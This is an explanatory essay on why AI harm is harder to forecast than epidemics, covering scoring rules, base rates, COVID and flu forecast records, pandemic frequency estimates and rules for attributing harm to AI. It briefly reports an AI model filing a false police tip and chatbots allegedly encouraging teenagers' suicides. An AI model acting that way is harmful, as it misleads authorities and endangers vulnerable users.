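# Forecasting harm from AI: why it is harder to check than epidemic forecasting, and which base rates can be used

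## What is a base rate, and when can a forecast be checked?

Forecasting harm from AI means estimating how often AI will injure people, cost them money or damage things they depend on, and how bad the worst cases will be. It borrows from weather forecasting, epidemiology and geopolitical prediction, where forecasters attach numbers to future events and later compare them with what happened, but this comparison is the hard part when the forecast is about AI.

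A forecast of how many people will die of influenza in the United States next week can be checked, at least approximately, within weeks, and the same question can be asked again seven days later. A forecast of whether an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people, or cause $100 billion of damage, before the end of 2050 may have to wait 24 years. The Forecasting Research Institute put the AI question to a standing panel in May and June 2026. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the probabilities as 62% from the median AI expert, 70% from the median superforecaster and 35% from the general public. Superforecasters are people with a record of high accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an earlier report on the same panel, limits the term to people who finished in the top 2% in a year of the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament, or who did very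 well on the public site Good Judgment Open. The superforecasters' figure is twice the public's, and nothing anyone can look up now would settle which group is closer to the truth.

Each of these percentages is a probability forecast, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a stated event is. Words express probability poorly. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion roughly a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean better odds. A few years later, Sherman Kent of the CIA asked 23 NATO analysts to turn such phrases into numbers. In Hickman's retelling in *How Not To Predict The Future*, "probable" could mean 30% to one reader and 80% to another. A forecast that vague is hard to check because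 it is consistent with almost any outcome.

A numerical forecast can be checked only against an equally definite outcome. Resolution means settling a forecasting question by a stated rule once the outcome is known. The 2026 survey also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count, though it could be read as a restriction of that kind, because the models were already out and the question concerned release. Without a rule fixed beforehand, forecasters who had predicted 2026 and those who had not could each have claimed to be right.

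### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability against the outcome. The usual rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The panel's three answers to the AI question would score as follows.

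| Forecast | Score if the event happens by 2050 | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 70% | (0.70 − 1)² = 0.090 | (0.70 − 0)² = 0.490 |
| Experts, 62% | (0.62 − 1)² = 0.144 | (0.62 − 0)² = 0.384 |
| General public, 35% | (0.35 − 1)² = 0.423 | (0.35 − 0)² = 0.123 |

A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so the original score runs from 0 to 2 and is double the one above. Researchers still mix up the two versions. For a forecast about whether Bashar al-Assad would stay in power, Mellers and colleagues write out the sum of both squared errors, but the results they print match the version that counts only one.

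The Brier score is proper, which means that honest reporting gives the best expected score. A forecaster who believes q and states p expects a penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, a forecaster who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines proper scores as rewards, where higher is better. Most recent work treats them as penalties, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out, but this changes only the sign.

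Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the events to which someone gives a 10% chance, about one in ten should happen. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts this way. When the forecast was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, which is consistent with good calibration. When the forecast was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The forecaster could tell wetter days from drier ones but was much too sure of rain. Only a series of forecasts can reveal this kind of error, because a single outcome can't show whether a 62% forecast was well calibrated.

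### Base rates, and the view from outside

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases, which are called the reference class. Mellers and colleagues quote a yearly risk of about 1 in 8 million that an American will die in a flood. The reference class is the whole population, so the figure is a starting point but fits someone on a flood plain rather poorly.

The base rate is also the standard that a forecaster has to beat. In Brier's worked example of ten forecasts, it rained on three days. A forecaster who couldn't tell which days were more likely to be rainy would do best to forecast 30% every day, which scores 0.21 on the single-form scale. The actual forecasts scored 0.095, so judging each day separately removed more than half of the error. A score needs this comparison because anyone can score well in a desert by predicting no rain. The base rate doesn't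 have to be exact. If the forecaster had used 20% from old records instead of the true 30%, the score would have worsened only to 0.22. For very rare events this tolerance is a defect, because the score barely separates good forecasts from bad ones. Gneiting and Raftery note that a forecast that only repeats the base rate is calibrated by construction but usually lacks sharpness, their term for how tightly a forecast concentrates on particular outcomes.

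Reasoning from a reference class is called the outside view, as opposed to the inside view, which starts from the particulars of the case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined both terms with Amos Tversky. His *Beware the 'inside view'* describes a team he belonged to in Israel in the 1970s, which was writing a school textbook on decision making. Everyone on the team privately guessed that the draft would take between one and a half and two and a half more years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had all taken at least seven years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. The book took another eight years. Fox had known all this about similar teams when he made his own guess, which was in the same range as everyone else's.

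One story is weak evidence, and Kahneman calls the close match with the outcome a fluke. The more general argument for the outside view is that a base rate from a properly chosen reference class gives the forecaster an estimate in the right range, which the particulars of the case can then move up or down. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, which Kahneman wrote with Dan Lovallo in 1993, describes people's strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

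The largest harms from AI may be unique in a way that most forecasting problems are not, and rival reference classes for an AI catastrophe give very different numbers. Taking the inside view, which means estimating from the details of the case, doesn't solve the problem either. Hickman, an experienced forecaster, broke an AI catastrophe down into steps in two plausible ways and got 16.1% from one and 1.7% from the other. If the forecasts were about finishing a textbook, such a gap would close over the years as chapters were completed or delayed, but there is no similar progress to check for a catastrophe that has never happened.

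### What makes a forecast checkable

Being easy to forecast and being easy to check are separate properties. SAS's *Hyndman's 5 Conditions for Easy Forecasting* (2021) gives the statistician Rob Hyndman's list of what makes something easy to forecast: the forecaster understands the causes, has plenty of data, and cannot change the outcome by forecasting it; the future resembles the past; and there is little random variation. Nobody can predict tomorrow's lottery numbers, an example from the textbook chapter *What can be forecast?*, but anyone can check a forecast of them by the following evening. A forecast of AI catastrophe could have the opposite problem, because someone might have the right theory but no way to demonstrate it.

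A forecast can be checked when it has a clear outcome and a trusted count of that outcome, the results arrive soon, there are many similar questions to check alongside it, and conditions stay the same while the results come in.

A clear forecasting question is harder to write than it seems. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) instructs AI agents that write forecasting questions to define every key term and name a source that is certain to exist on the day of resolution. Its example of a failure is a question on whether global AI investment will pass $150 billion "according to a report published by Gartner, McKinsey, or similar", since such a report may never appear. In the question about 2050, the 50 deaths are easier to check than "AI-driven", which requires attribution, meaning a decision about whether, and how far, AI caused the harm. Where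 no source can settle a question, *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) suggests a "resolution council" of people who would decide by judgement. This produces an answer, but the forecaster is then partly predicting what the council will decide.

Even influenza deaths lack a fully reliable count. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a model to estimate that flu killed at least 24,000 people in the 2025–26 season. So far, 191 child deaths have been reported, and the immunization group IZ Summit Partners (2026) expects the total to rise as late data arrive. The opening question about next week's deaths is therefore harder to check than it looks. The agency's weekly forecast has a better target, laboratory-confirmed hospital admissions. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) put the likely number for the week ending November 28 at between 8,300 and 34,400.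 Hospitals must report these admissions, and all forecasters are checked against the same count. The count is still imperfect, because in 30 states fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data in the latest week before that forecast.

Flu forecasts are also checked soon and often. Hospital admissions up to November 7 were public by November 11. CDC's *Flu Forecasting* (2026) reports that 36 groups supplied 46 forecasts that week and that the agency grades the forecasts at the end of every season. Quick, repeated feedback matters because people learn from it. Kahneman and Klein, who began with opposing views on the worth of expert intuition, agree in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that it deserves trust only where the environment is predictable and the expert has had the chance to learn its regularities, however confident the expert feels.

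Judging forecasters also takes many questions. In September 2022 Hickman gave a 72% chance that Xi Jinping would still lead the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year, while the crowd on the same platform gave 94%. Xi stayed, so the crowd scored 0.004 and Hickman 0.078 (lower is better), but both had favored the correct outcome, and we can't tell from a single result which probability was better. We could tell from a hundred similar questions, because about 6 would go the other way if 94% was right for them, and about 28 if 72% was right. This is why the tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied needed more than 500 questions and gathered over a million forecasts. Forecasters also have to answer the same questions, because, as Gneiting and Raftery warn, a good score on an easy set may only reflect how easy the questions were.

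AI most clearly fails the last condition, stability. Records of harm from the chatbots of 2023 cover products that hardly anyone still uses. A forecast can also change the outcome, because people who act on a warning may prevent the harm it predicted.

The question about 2050 has a reasonably clear threshold but few of the other features that make a forecast checkable. It can resolve as yes on any day, but as no only when 2050 is over, so forecasters who expect a no cannot be proved right for 24 years.

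### Three kinds of AI harm

How much of this difficulty applies depends on the harm, and talk of "AI risk" in general hides the differences.

Frequent small harms affect many people, each to a limited degree. Examples include voice-cloning fraud, leaked personal data and unfair automated decisions. These harms leave records. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) counts 1,498 incidents in the MIT AI Incident Tracker as of June 2026, 567 of them caused by malicious actors. Some of these harms also have an annual total. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. One can check that forecast against the FBI's next annual figure, but the figure covers all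 cyber-enabled crime and does not isolate AI's share.

A base rate for harm is the number of harms divided by exposure, the amount of opportunity for a harm to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. If scams double while use triples, the rate drops by a third even though twice as many people have lost money. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore builds each monitoring question from a subject, an opportunity, a risk event and a timeframe, and tracks how harm and exposure each change from one period to the next.

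Rare serious accidents kill dozens of people or do enormous damage in a single event. The question about 2050 asks about an event of this kind. The panel thought the most likely sources were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Such events are too rare for yearly scoring, but other technologies have had accidents on this scale, and the question could be settled before 2050. The experts gave a 50% chance that the event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035. Combined with their 62% forecast for 2050, this implies a chance of roughly 31% by 2035.

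The same survey also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For 2050, the median expert gave a probability of 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Such a catastrophe has no precedent, so the count in AI's own record is zero, and there is no obvious way to turn that count into a probability.

Sources use labels such as "catastrophic" differently, so the thresholds are a better guide. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. These estimates are not directly comparable with the panel's 1% or 5%, because MIT's definition of "catastrophic" includes damage of more than $100 billion, which is about the panel's threshold for a serious accident. The definition also includes the collapse of democratic norms, for which no agency publishes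 a count.

### Harm and capability

A capability forecast is about what AI systems can do, while a harm forecast is about what happens to people, which also depends on who uses the systems, for what, and with which safeguards. Capability forecasts are usually easier to check, because a tester can set a task instead of waiting for an accident. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. We can check that forecast by finding out whether a proof exists and what part AI had in it, but the result would not give us a rate for any harm.

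Conditional questions combine the two kinds of forecast by asking how likely a harm is if AI capability reaches a certain level. In the Forecasting Research Institute's slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. For cybercrime losses reported in 2031, the median expert forecast was $46 billion in the slow scenario and $70 billion in the rapid one. Conditional questions separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous a given AI would be. However, at most one of the two scenarios can come true, so the forecasts for at least one of them can never be scored.

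## How are epidemics forecast, and how accurate are the forecasts?

Epidemic forecasters predict the course of outbreaks that have already begun, such as how many people will enter hospital with influenza next week, and estimate the chance that a new pandemic will begin. Nearly all the scored forecasts that make epidemiology look like an example for other fields concern outbreaks already under way. Estimates of the chance of a new pandemic are much harder to check, and published ones differ several-fold.

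### How an outbreak grows

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. The generation time, g, is the average number of days between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. If both stay constant, new cases multiply by R in every generation, and so by R^(t/g) over t days. The outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1.

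Suppose the generation time is 5 days and 1,000 people a day are now catching the disease. Four weeks contain 5.6 generations, so by the end of that time daily infections would reach about 4,000 if R is 1.3 and about 19,000 if R is 1.7.

| Weeks ahead | New cases a day at R = 1.3 | New cases a day at R = 1.7 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,440 | 2,100 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2,080 | 4,420 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 3,010 | 9,290 | 3.1 |
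| 4 | 4,350 | 19,500 | 4.5 |

A forecaster who assumes R = 1.5 will be wrong by roughly a fifth after one week, whichever of the two values is true. After four weeks, the forecast will be about 9,700 cases a day, which is either more than double the true number or half of it. When R is close to 1, the forecaster may not even know whether cases will rise or fall. In four weeks, 1,000 cases a day become about 550 if R is 0.9 and about 1,700 if R is 1.1.

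Forecasters infer R from case counts that arrive late, because nobody observes it directly. R also changes as people become immune, new variants spread and people change their habits, sometimes because a forecast has alarmed them. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* cites a general view among researchers that accuracy falls quickly beyond a month, and gives these same reasons: transmission is non-linear, and contact between people can change abruptly.

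### Forecasts of deaths and cases

In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from universities, companies, government agencies and individuals in a common format. The forecasters gave a best guess and ranges called prediction intervals. A 95% prediction interval should contain the eventual count 95% of the time, and coverage is the share of intervals that do contain it.

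The hub's evaluators use the weighted interval score because the Brier score doesn't suit forecasts of this kind. The weighted interval score penalizes the width of each interval, and adds a much larger penalty for every unit by which the outcome falls outside it. For a 95% interval, the penalty for missing by one death is 40 times the penalty for making the interval one death wider. Lower scores are better, and the rule is proper, so neither falsely precise nor needlessly wide intervals improve a forecaster's score on average.

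Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models that forecast weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021, in 55 locations (the 50 states, four other jurisdictions and the United States as a whole). They compared each model with a baseline that repeated the latest week's count and based its uncertainty on past weekly changes. An ensemble that combined all the eligible forecasts into one performed best, with 39% less error than the baseline. Its 95% intervals contained the actual count 90% of the time. Nine models did no better than the baseline, and one of them had more than three times the baseline's error.

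The ensemble produced the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it performed best overall because it was rarely far off. It ranked in the top half of models for more than three-quarters of its forecasts, something no individual model did.

Error grew as models forecast further ahead, as expected from the arithmetic of R. Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts, and the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state had 2.9 to 4 times the one-week error. But the baseline, which assumed no change, worsened faster than most models did, so four-week forecasts generally improved on it more than one-week forecasts did. Only 11 models beat the baseline at one week, compared with 19 at four weeks.

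The models did worst when the trend was changing. Cramer and colleagues found that the models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the actual number of deaths less than 80% of the time.

Case forecasts had the same fault, but more severely. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained the reported number of cases less than half the time. In November 2020, this was true even of the ensemble's forecasts for the following week. CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021, after repeated failures of this kind. In the last set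 it posted, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most locations at every horizon from one to four weeks ahead.

Deaths were much easier to forecast than cases because people who die of COVID-19 have usually appeared in the case counts first. Forecasters of deaths can therefore look at recent cases, but the standard surveillance data give forecasters of cases no comparable early signal. Death forecasts are also less useful because earlier infections have already partly determined the outcome. A health department that waits for a rise in expected deaths has lost time it could have used to prevent infections.

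Overconfidence made the case forecasts worse. The no-change baseline beat most teams when cases were rising or falling, even though its central forecast is always that cases will stay level. Lopez and colleagues attribute this to its wider prediction intervals, which more often included the actual number of cases.

A good average can hide such failures. If a forecaster's 95% intervals contain the actual outcome 98% of the time in four weeks out of five, and 58% of the time in the fifth, their overall coverage is 90%. If the bad weeks are the ones in which hospitals fill up, that average is of little use to the people running them. But Cramer and colleagues point out that judging forecasters only on the bad weeks would reward anyone who regularly predicts dramatic changes, including changes that never happen.

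### The record since the pandemic

Influenza forecasts now have a comparable record. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) scores three seasons of forecasts of US hospital admissions, from the current week to three weeks ahead. CDC's working ensemble takes the median of the forecasts that teams submit. The results below compare this ensemble with a no-change baseline.

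| Season | Error below baseline, national | 95% interval coverage, national | Error below baseline, states | 95% interval coverage, states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 30% | 81% | 27% | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 26% | 91% | 26% | 92% |
| 2024–25 | 44% | 92% | 40% | 91% |

These figures are respectable, although the intervals were too narrow in every season. Frutos and colleagues also tested whether CDC could do better by giving more weight to models that had been accurate over the previous two, four or six weeks. Some version of this beat the unweighted median in each season, but not the same one each time. Weighting on six weeks of results helped in the first two seasons but did worse than the unweighted median in the third, when admissions had several peaks and changed quickly. So even with weekly scores, it is hard to know in advance which model to trust.

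*A Decade of the Center for Disease Control and Prevention′s FluSight* covers ten seasons of CDC's influenza forecasting challenge. No type of model was consistently the best, but CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Teams that had taken part for more years tended to be more accurate, and this relationship was statistically significant in four seasons. This is consistent with forecasters learning from their scores, though weaker teams may also have been more likely to drop out.

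Sudden changes still make forecasts less accurate. CDC warned in *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* that accuracy had again declined during rapid changes in the 2025–26 season. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, the 90% intervals for forecasts up to 14 days ahead often contained close to 90% of the observed values. For influenza, coverage dropped in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected.

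AI may make forecasts more accurate. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, guided by a search for the versions that score best. Applied to US hospital admissions for COVID-19 in the 2024–25 season, its forecasts had an average weighted interval score of 26, against 29 for the official ensemble, or about 10% less error. The test was retrospective, whereas the hub's teams had to submit their forecasts each week before the outcome was known. The method also requires a way to score programs, which is available here because forecasts can be compared with new hospital counts each week.

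### Scenario projections

To look more than a few weeks ahead, modelers often use scenario projections instead of forecasts. A scenario projection estimates what would happen if certain assumptions held, while a forecast estimates what will happen and includes all the uncertainty about policy, behavior and new variants.

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub began work in December 2020. In a typical round, its organizers chose two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and the transmissibility of a new variant, and set a low and a high value for each. This gave four scenarios. Four to nine teams then projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths under each, 12 to 52 weeks ahead.

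Such a projection can miss because either its assumptions or its model was wrong. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two causes in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. They first checked how long the assumptions held. The scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks (median 16) before an unforeseen variant invalidated their assumptions. This kind of disruption occurred in 7 of the 14 published rounds. One additional round was never released because the Omicron variant had already made its assumptions obsolete.

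To judge the models, Howerton and colleagues kept only the weeks and scenarios in which the assumptions had roughly come true, 31% of the total. In these, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the observed value about 79% of the time, compared with about 40% for the typical individual model. Combining the models again reduced overconfidence, but the ensemble's intervals were still much too narrow. The other 69% of weeks and scenarios provided no evidence for or against the models. Conditional questions about slow and rapid AI progress raise the same difficulty.

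CDC uses scenarios in its yearly outlook for the respiratory disease season. In August 2025 it expected the combined winter peak of hospital admissions for COVID-19, influenza and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) to be within 20% of the previous season's peak of 19.5 per 100,000 people. The actual peak was 16.6, so the outlook was right. But it was badly wrong for COVID-19 alone. CDC expected a peak similar to or higher than the previous season's 4.2 per 100,000, and the actual peak was 2.0. The scenario model did predict the timing to within about a week.

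CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* also shows that a forecast's score can depend on how strictly a rule is read, even where the counts are good. The agency had expected the RSV peak, too, to be within 20% of the previous one. The peak fell from 3.9 to 3.0 per 100,000, a drop of about 23%. CDC describes this as approximately 20% lower and counts it as consistent with the outlook, but a strict judge would have scored the forecast as a miss.

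### How often does a severe pandemic begin?

All of these forecasts are for diseases that are already spreading. Researchers need a much longer record to estimate how often a new disease will appear and become severe, because a pandemic as deadly as the 1918–1920 influenza may not recur for centuries.

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled data on 395 epidemics that occurred between 1600 and 1945. They stopped at 1945 because they wanted to know how diseases behave without the vaccines and effective treatments that cut many later epidemics short. For 182 of the epidemics, historical sources give both a duration and a death toll. The researchers divided each death toll by the duration and by the world population at the time to get the epidemic's intensity, in deaths per thousand people per year. The 1918 pandemic had an intensity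 of 5.7.

They then fitted a curve for the probability H that an epidemic, once it has begun, exceeds a given intensity i:

H(i) = 0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) / 0.0113)^(−1/1.40)

The factor 0.38 is the share of recorded epidemics with an intensity above a low threshold of 0.001. The exponent, about −0.71, determines how quickly the probability falls as intensity rises. Among severe epidemics, those at least ten times as intense are only about five times rarer. For i = 5.7, the formula gives a probability of about 0.35%, or roughly one epidemic in 285.

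The yearly risk also depends on how many epidemics begin. If n epidemics start in a year, the probability that at least one reaches the 1918 level is 1 − (1 − H)^n, which for such small values is close to n × H. Marani and colleagues held the curve fixed and let n vary, averaging over 20-year periods. They found that the yearly probability of a 1918-scale event has ranged from 0.11% to 0.89% since 1600. Around 1918 it was about 0.55%, or once in 181 years. From 2000 to 2019, when about one new epidemic began every three years, it was about 0.11%, or once in nearly 880 years. If environmental change tripled the rate at which diseases emerge, which the researchers consider possible, the interval would shrink to 292 years.

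The base rate for severe pandemics has varied eightfold over four centuries, and a forecaster has to decide which period resembles the coming decades. The estimate also depends on the method. A conventional analysis of the same record, which assumes that epidemics arise at a constant rate, gives one 1918-scale event in 235 years.

In the original version of the paper, Marani and colleagues gave the current interval as 400 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 332 to 489. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (March 2023) more than doubled that estimate, putting it far outside the original confidence interval. The confidence interval reflected errors in the historical death tolls and durations, but could not allow for a mistake in the analysis itself. The corrected paper's summary still gives the old figure of 38% for the chance of living through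 a pandemic similar to COVID-19, although the calculation in the text now gives 17%.

*Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) cites a model built for the insurance industry that puts the probability of an influenza pandemic on the scale of 1918 at 0.5% to 1.0% a year. This is four to nine times the current estimate from the historical record, even though the model's figure covers only influenza. Part of the gap may come from how "scale" is defined. An intensity of 5.7 per thousand would now mean about 45 million deaths a year, whereas an earlier estimate quoted in the paper is that a 1918-type pandemic in 2015 would have killed 21 to 33 million people in total.

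A century without a 1918-scale pandemic would favor the lower estimate of the yearly probability without ruling out the higher ones. The chance of such a century is 89% if the yearly probability is 0.11%, 61% if it is 0.5%, and 37% if it is 1%.

Forecasts of a pandemic's onset are hard to check, but estimates of its probability rest on centuries of cases and on a process that scientists have observed many times. Forecasters can use records of hundreds of smaller epidemics to estimate how the probability falls as severity rises. Fan and colleagues count six influenza pandemics since the 1700s that were milder than that of 1918 but still killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population. These records don't include a separate rate for epidemics that people might cause, with or without the help of AI. In natural epidemics, a pathogen passes from animals to people and then spreads from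 person to person, and researchers can study both steps without waiting for a pandemic.

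## Why is harm from AI harder to forecast than an epidemic?

Forecasting harm from AI is more like estimating the chance of a new pandemic than predicting next week's flu admissions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison for forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the think tank RAND. They use the term for AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In both fields the stakes are high, researchers know little for certain about the underlying process, and the events are too rare to give forecasters regular feedback.

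Losses from even a common AI harm, such as voice-cloning fraud, are harder to forecast and check than flu admissions, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Forecasting is also hard because AI systems change before a record of their harms builds up, someone has to decide whether AI caused each harm, a harm can stay hidden for months, and people who hear a warning may act on it and change the outcome. Epidemic forecasters face the same problems, usually in a milder form.

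### Rates that expire

A rate taken from past cases applies to the future only if the conditions that produced those cases still hold. With AI they often don't, because developers replace their models within months and change the safeguards in between, and users keep finding new uses for them. Suppose a harm happens about once a month and the developer replaces the model after six months. An estimate based on those six cases would typically be off by about 40% from chance alone, and forecasters would have to start counting again with the next model.

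New abilities also make possible harms that could not have appeared in earlier records. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case*, reports that in July 2026 the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about a murder. Most chatbots in 2023 could only return text to their users, so the fact that they had sent the police no false tips was no guide to whether a model that operates websites would.

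A forecaster might try to adjust the old rates for capability by estimating how the frequency of a harm changes as models improve, then projecting the improvement. This requires a consistent measure of model capability. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public data up to August 12, 2026 to see whether such a measure exists. The audit concerns forecasts of AI progress and contains no harm rates, but faults in the capability data also affect any harm forecast that depends on capability.

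Costa selected 62 AI systems and looked for the amount of computing used to train each one and its 50% time horizon. The time horizon, published by the research organization METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. Costa found both numbers for only seven systems. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no estimate of training compute, including all those released in 2026. METR had not measured any of the 35 systems whose weights anyone can download.

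METR's test of time horizons also changed. Seven models had results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1, and Costa fitted a line to them on a logarithmic scale. The slope was 1.206, so a model with twice another's time horizon on the old version would have about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. Sarma and colleagues cite a doubling time of roughly seven months. If that was the pace on the old version, the doubling time on the new one would be 5.8 months. Over four years, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 116 on the old version and about 309 on the new one, even though the models are the same.

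With only seven models, the slope is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 models measured on both versions. There are also few independent measurements to check against, since 52 of the 71 in the audit came from METR's program. Costa chose the systems by hand, so these shares may not hold for AI in general. Costa recommends treating the choice of test and test version as part of the forecast's uncertainty.

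Viruses change quickly as well. An unforeseen variant typically invalidated the assumptions of the US scenario projections for COVID-19 within months. Epidemic forecasters can update their projections because a new variant still passes from person to person, hospitals still count patients the same way, and a few weeks of data are enough to re-estimate the reproduction number R. Nobody has found an equivalent of R for AI that forecasters could re-estimate after each release and use to project next month's harm.

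A better objection is that much of the harm depends on human factors that change slowly. The FBI's total for losses from cyber-enabled crime grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, while several generations of models came out, and a forecaster can extend that trend without knowing which model criminals use. Extending the trend is probably the right approach for frequent harms, even when AI's share of the total is unknown. It doesn't help with harms that depend on an ability no earlier system had.

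### Deciding what AI caused

Epidemiologists can estimate how many people an epidemic killed without deciding why any particular person died. They subtract the number of deaths expected for the time of year from the actual number. If a country normally has 10,000 deaths in a week of January and now has 13,000, the excess is 3,000. This works when the effect is large compared with ordinary variation and begins at a fairly definite time.

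Few effects of AI meet these conditions. In a country with 50,000 suicides a year, chance alone would typically move the total by more than 200 in either direction. If conversations with chatbots led to 100 additional deaths, the increase would not be detectable in the annual total. Chatbot use has also spread gradually, so there are no distinct periods before and after its adoption to compare. Someone therefore has to judge, case by case, whether a chatbot led to a death.

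Excess deaths also measure a net effect, whereas forecasting questions are usually about the gross number of deaths AI causes. If self-driving cars kill 1,000 people on journeys where human drivers would have killed 2,000, the gross number is 1,000 deaths, but the net effect is 1,000 fewer deaths.

Rules for judging individual cases vary in strictness. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, uses a lenient one. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the AI system. If not, AI is "implicated", even if it was not the main cause. The database records allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

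A question on the prediction site Manifold, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?*, is stricter. The harm must be a direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output, and ordinary software bugs and simple narrow-purpose models don't count. Two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus are stricter still. According to the post *probability of ai caused disaster*, they require an AI system "behaving unexpectedly" and exclude disasters that a human ordered or that resulted from human negligence, such as failing to monitor the AI.

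Here is how these rules would treat three hard cases, leaving aside the minimum number of deaths or dollars that some of them require.

| Case | AI Incident Database | Manifold | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide after conversations with a chatbot | Counts, if a source alleges that the chatbot played an important part | Counts, if the chatbot persuaded the person | Depends on whether the chatbot behaved unexpectedly and whether its maker was negligent |
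| Break-in by an AI agent during a security test | Counts | Counts | Doubtful, because human error helped to cause it |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes | Counts, and is on the list | Does not count if the control software was ordinary software | Does not count unless the control software was AI |

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to take his own life. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's reply, which blames his misuse of the product "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed". LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the family's account that Mathias, who died in April 2026, had no history of mental illness and that the police identified long philosophical discussions with an AI as a contributing factor. Even if the discussions contributed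 to his death, the case may not pass the database's test, which depends on whether he would probably have died anyway, and nobody can observe that.

Manifold's rule is also unclear about such deaths. It values each death at $10 million and gives "a chatbot convinces 100 people to commit suicide" as an example that would reach the $1 billion threshold. But it requires a single event and excludes the cumulative damage of several incidents. If 100 people died over two years after 100 separate conversations, their deaths would seem to count under the example but not under the exclusion.

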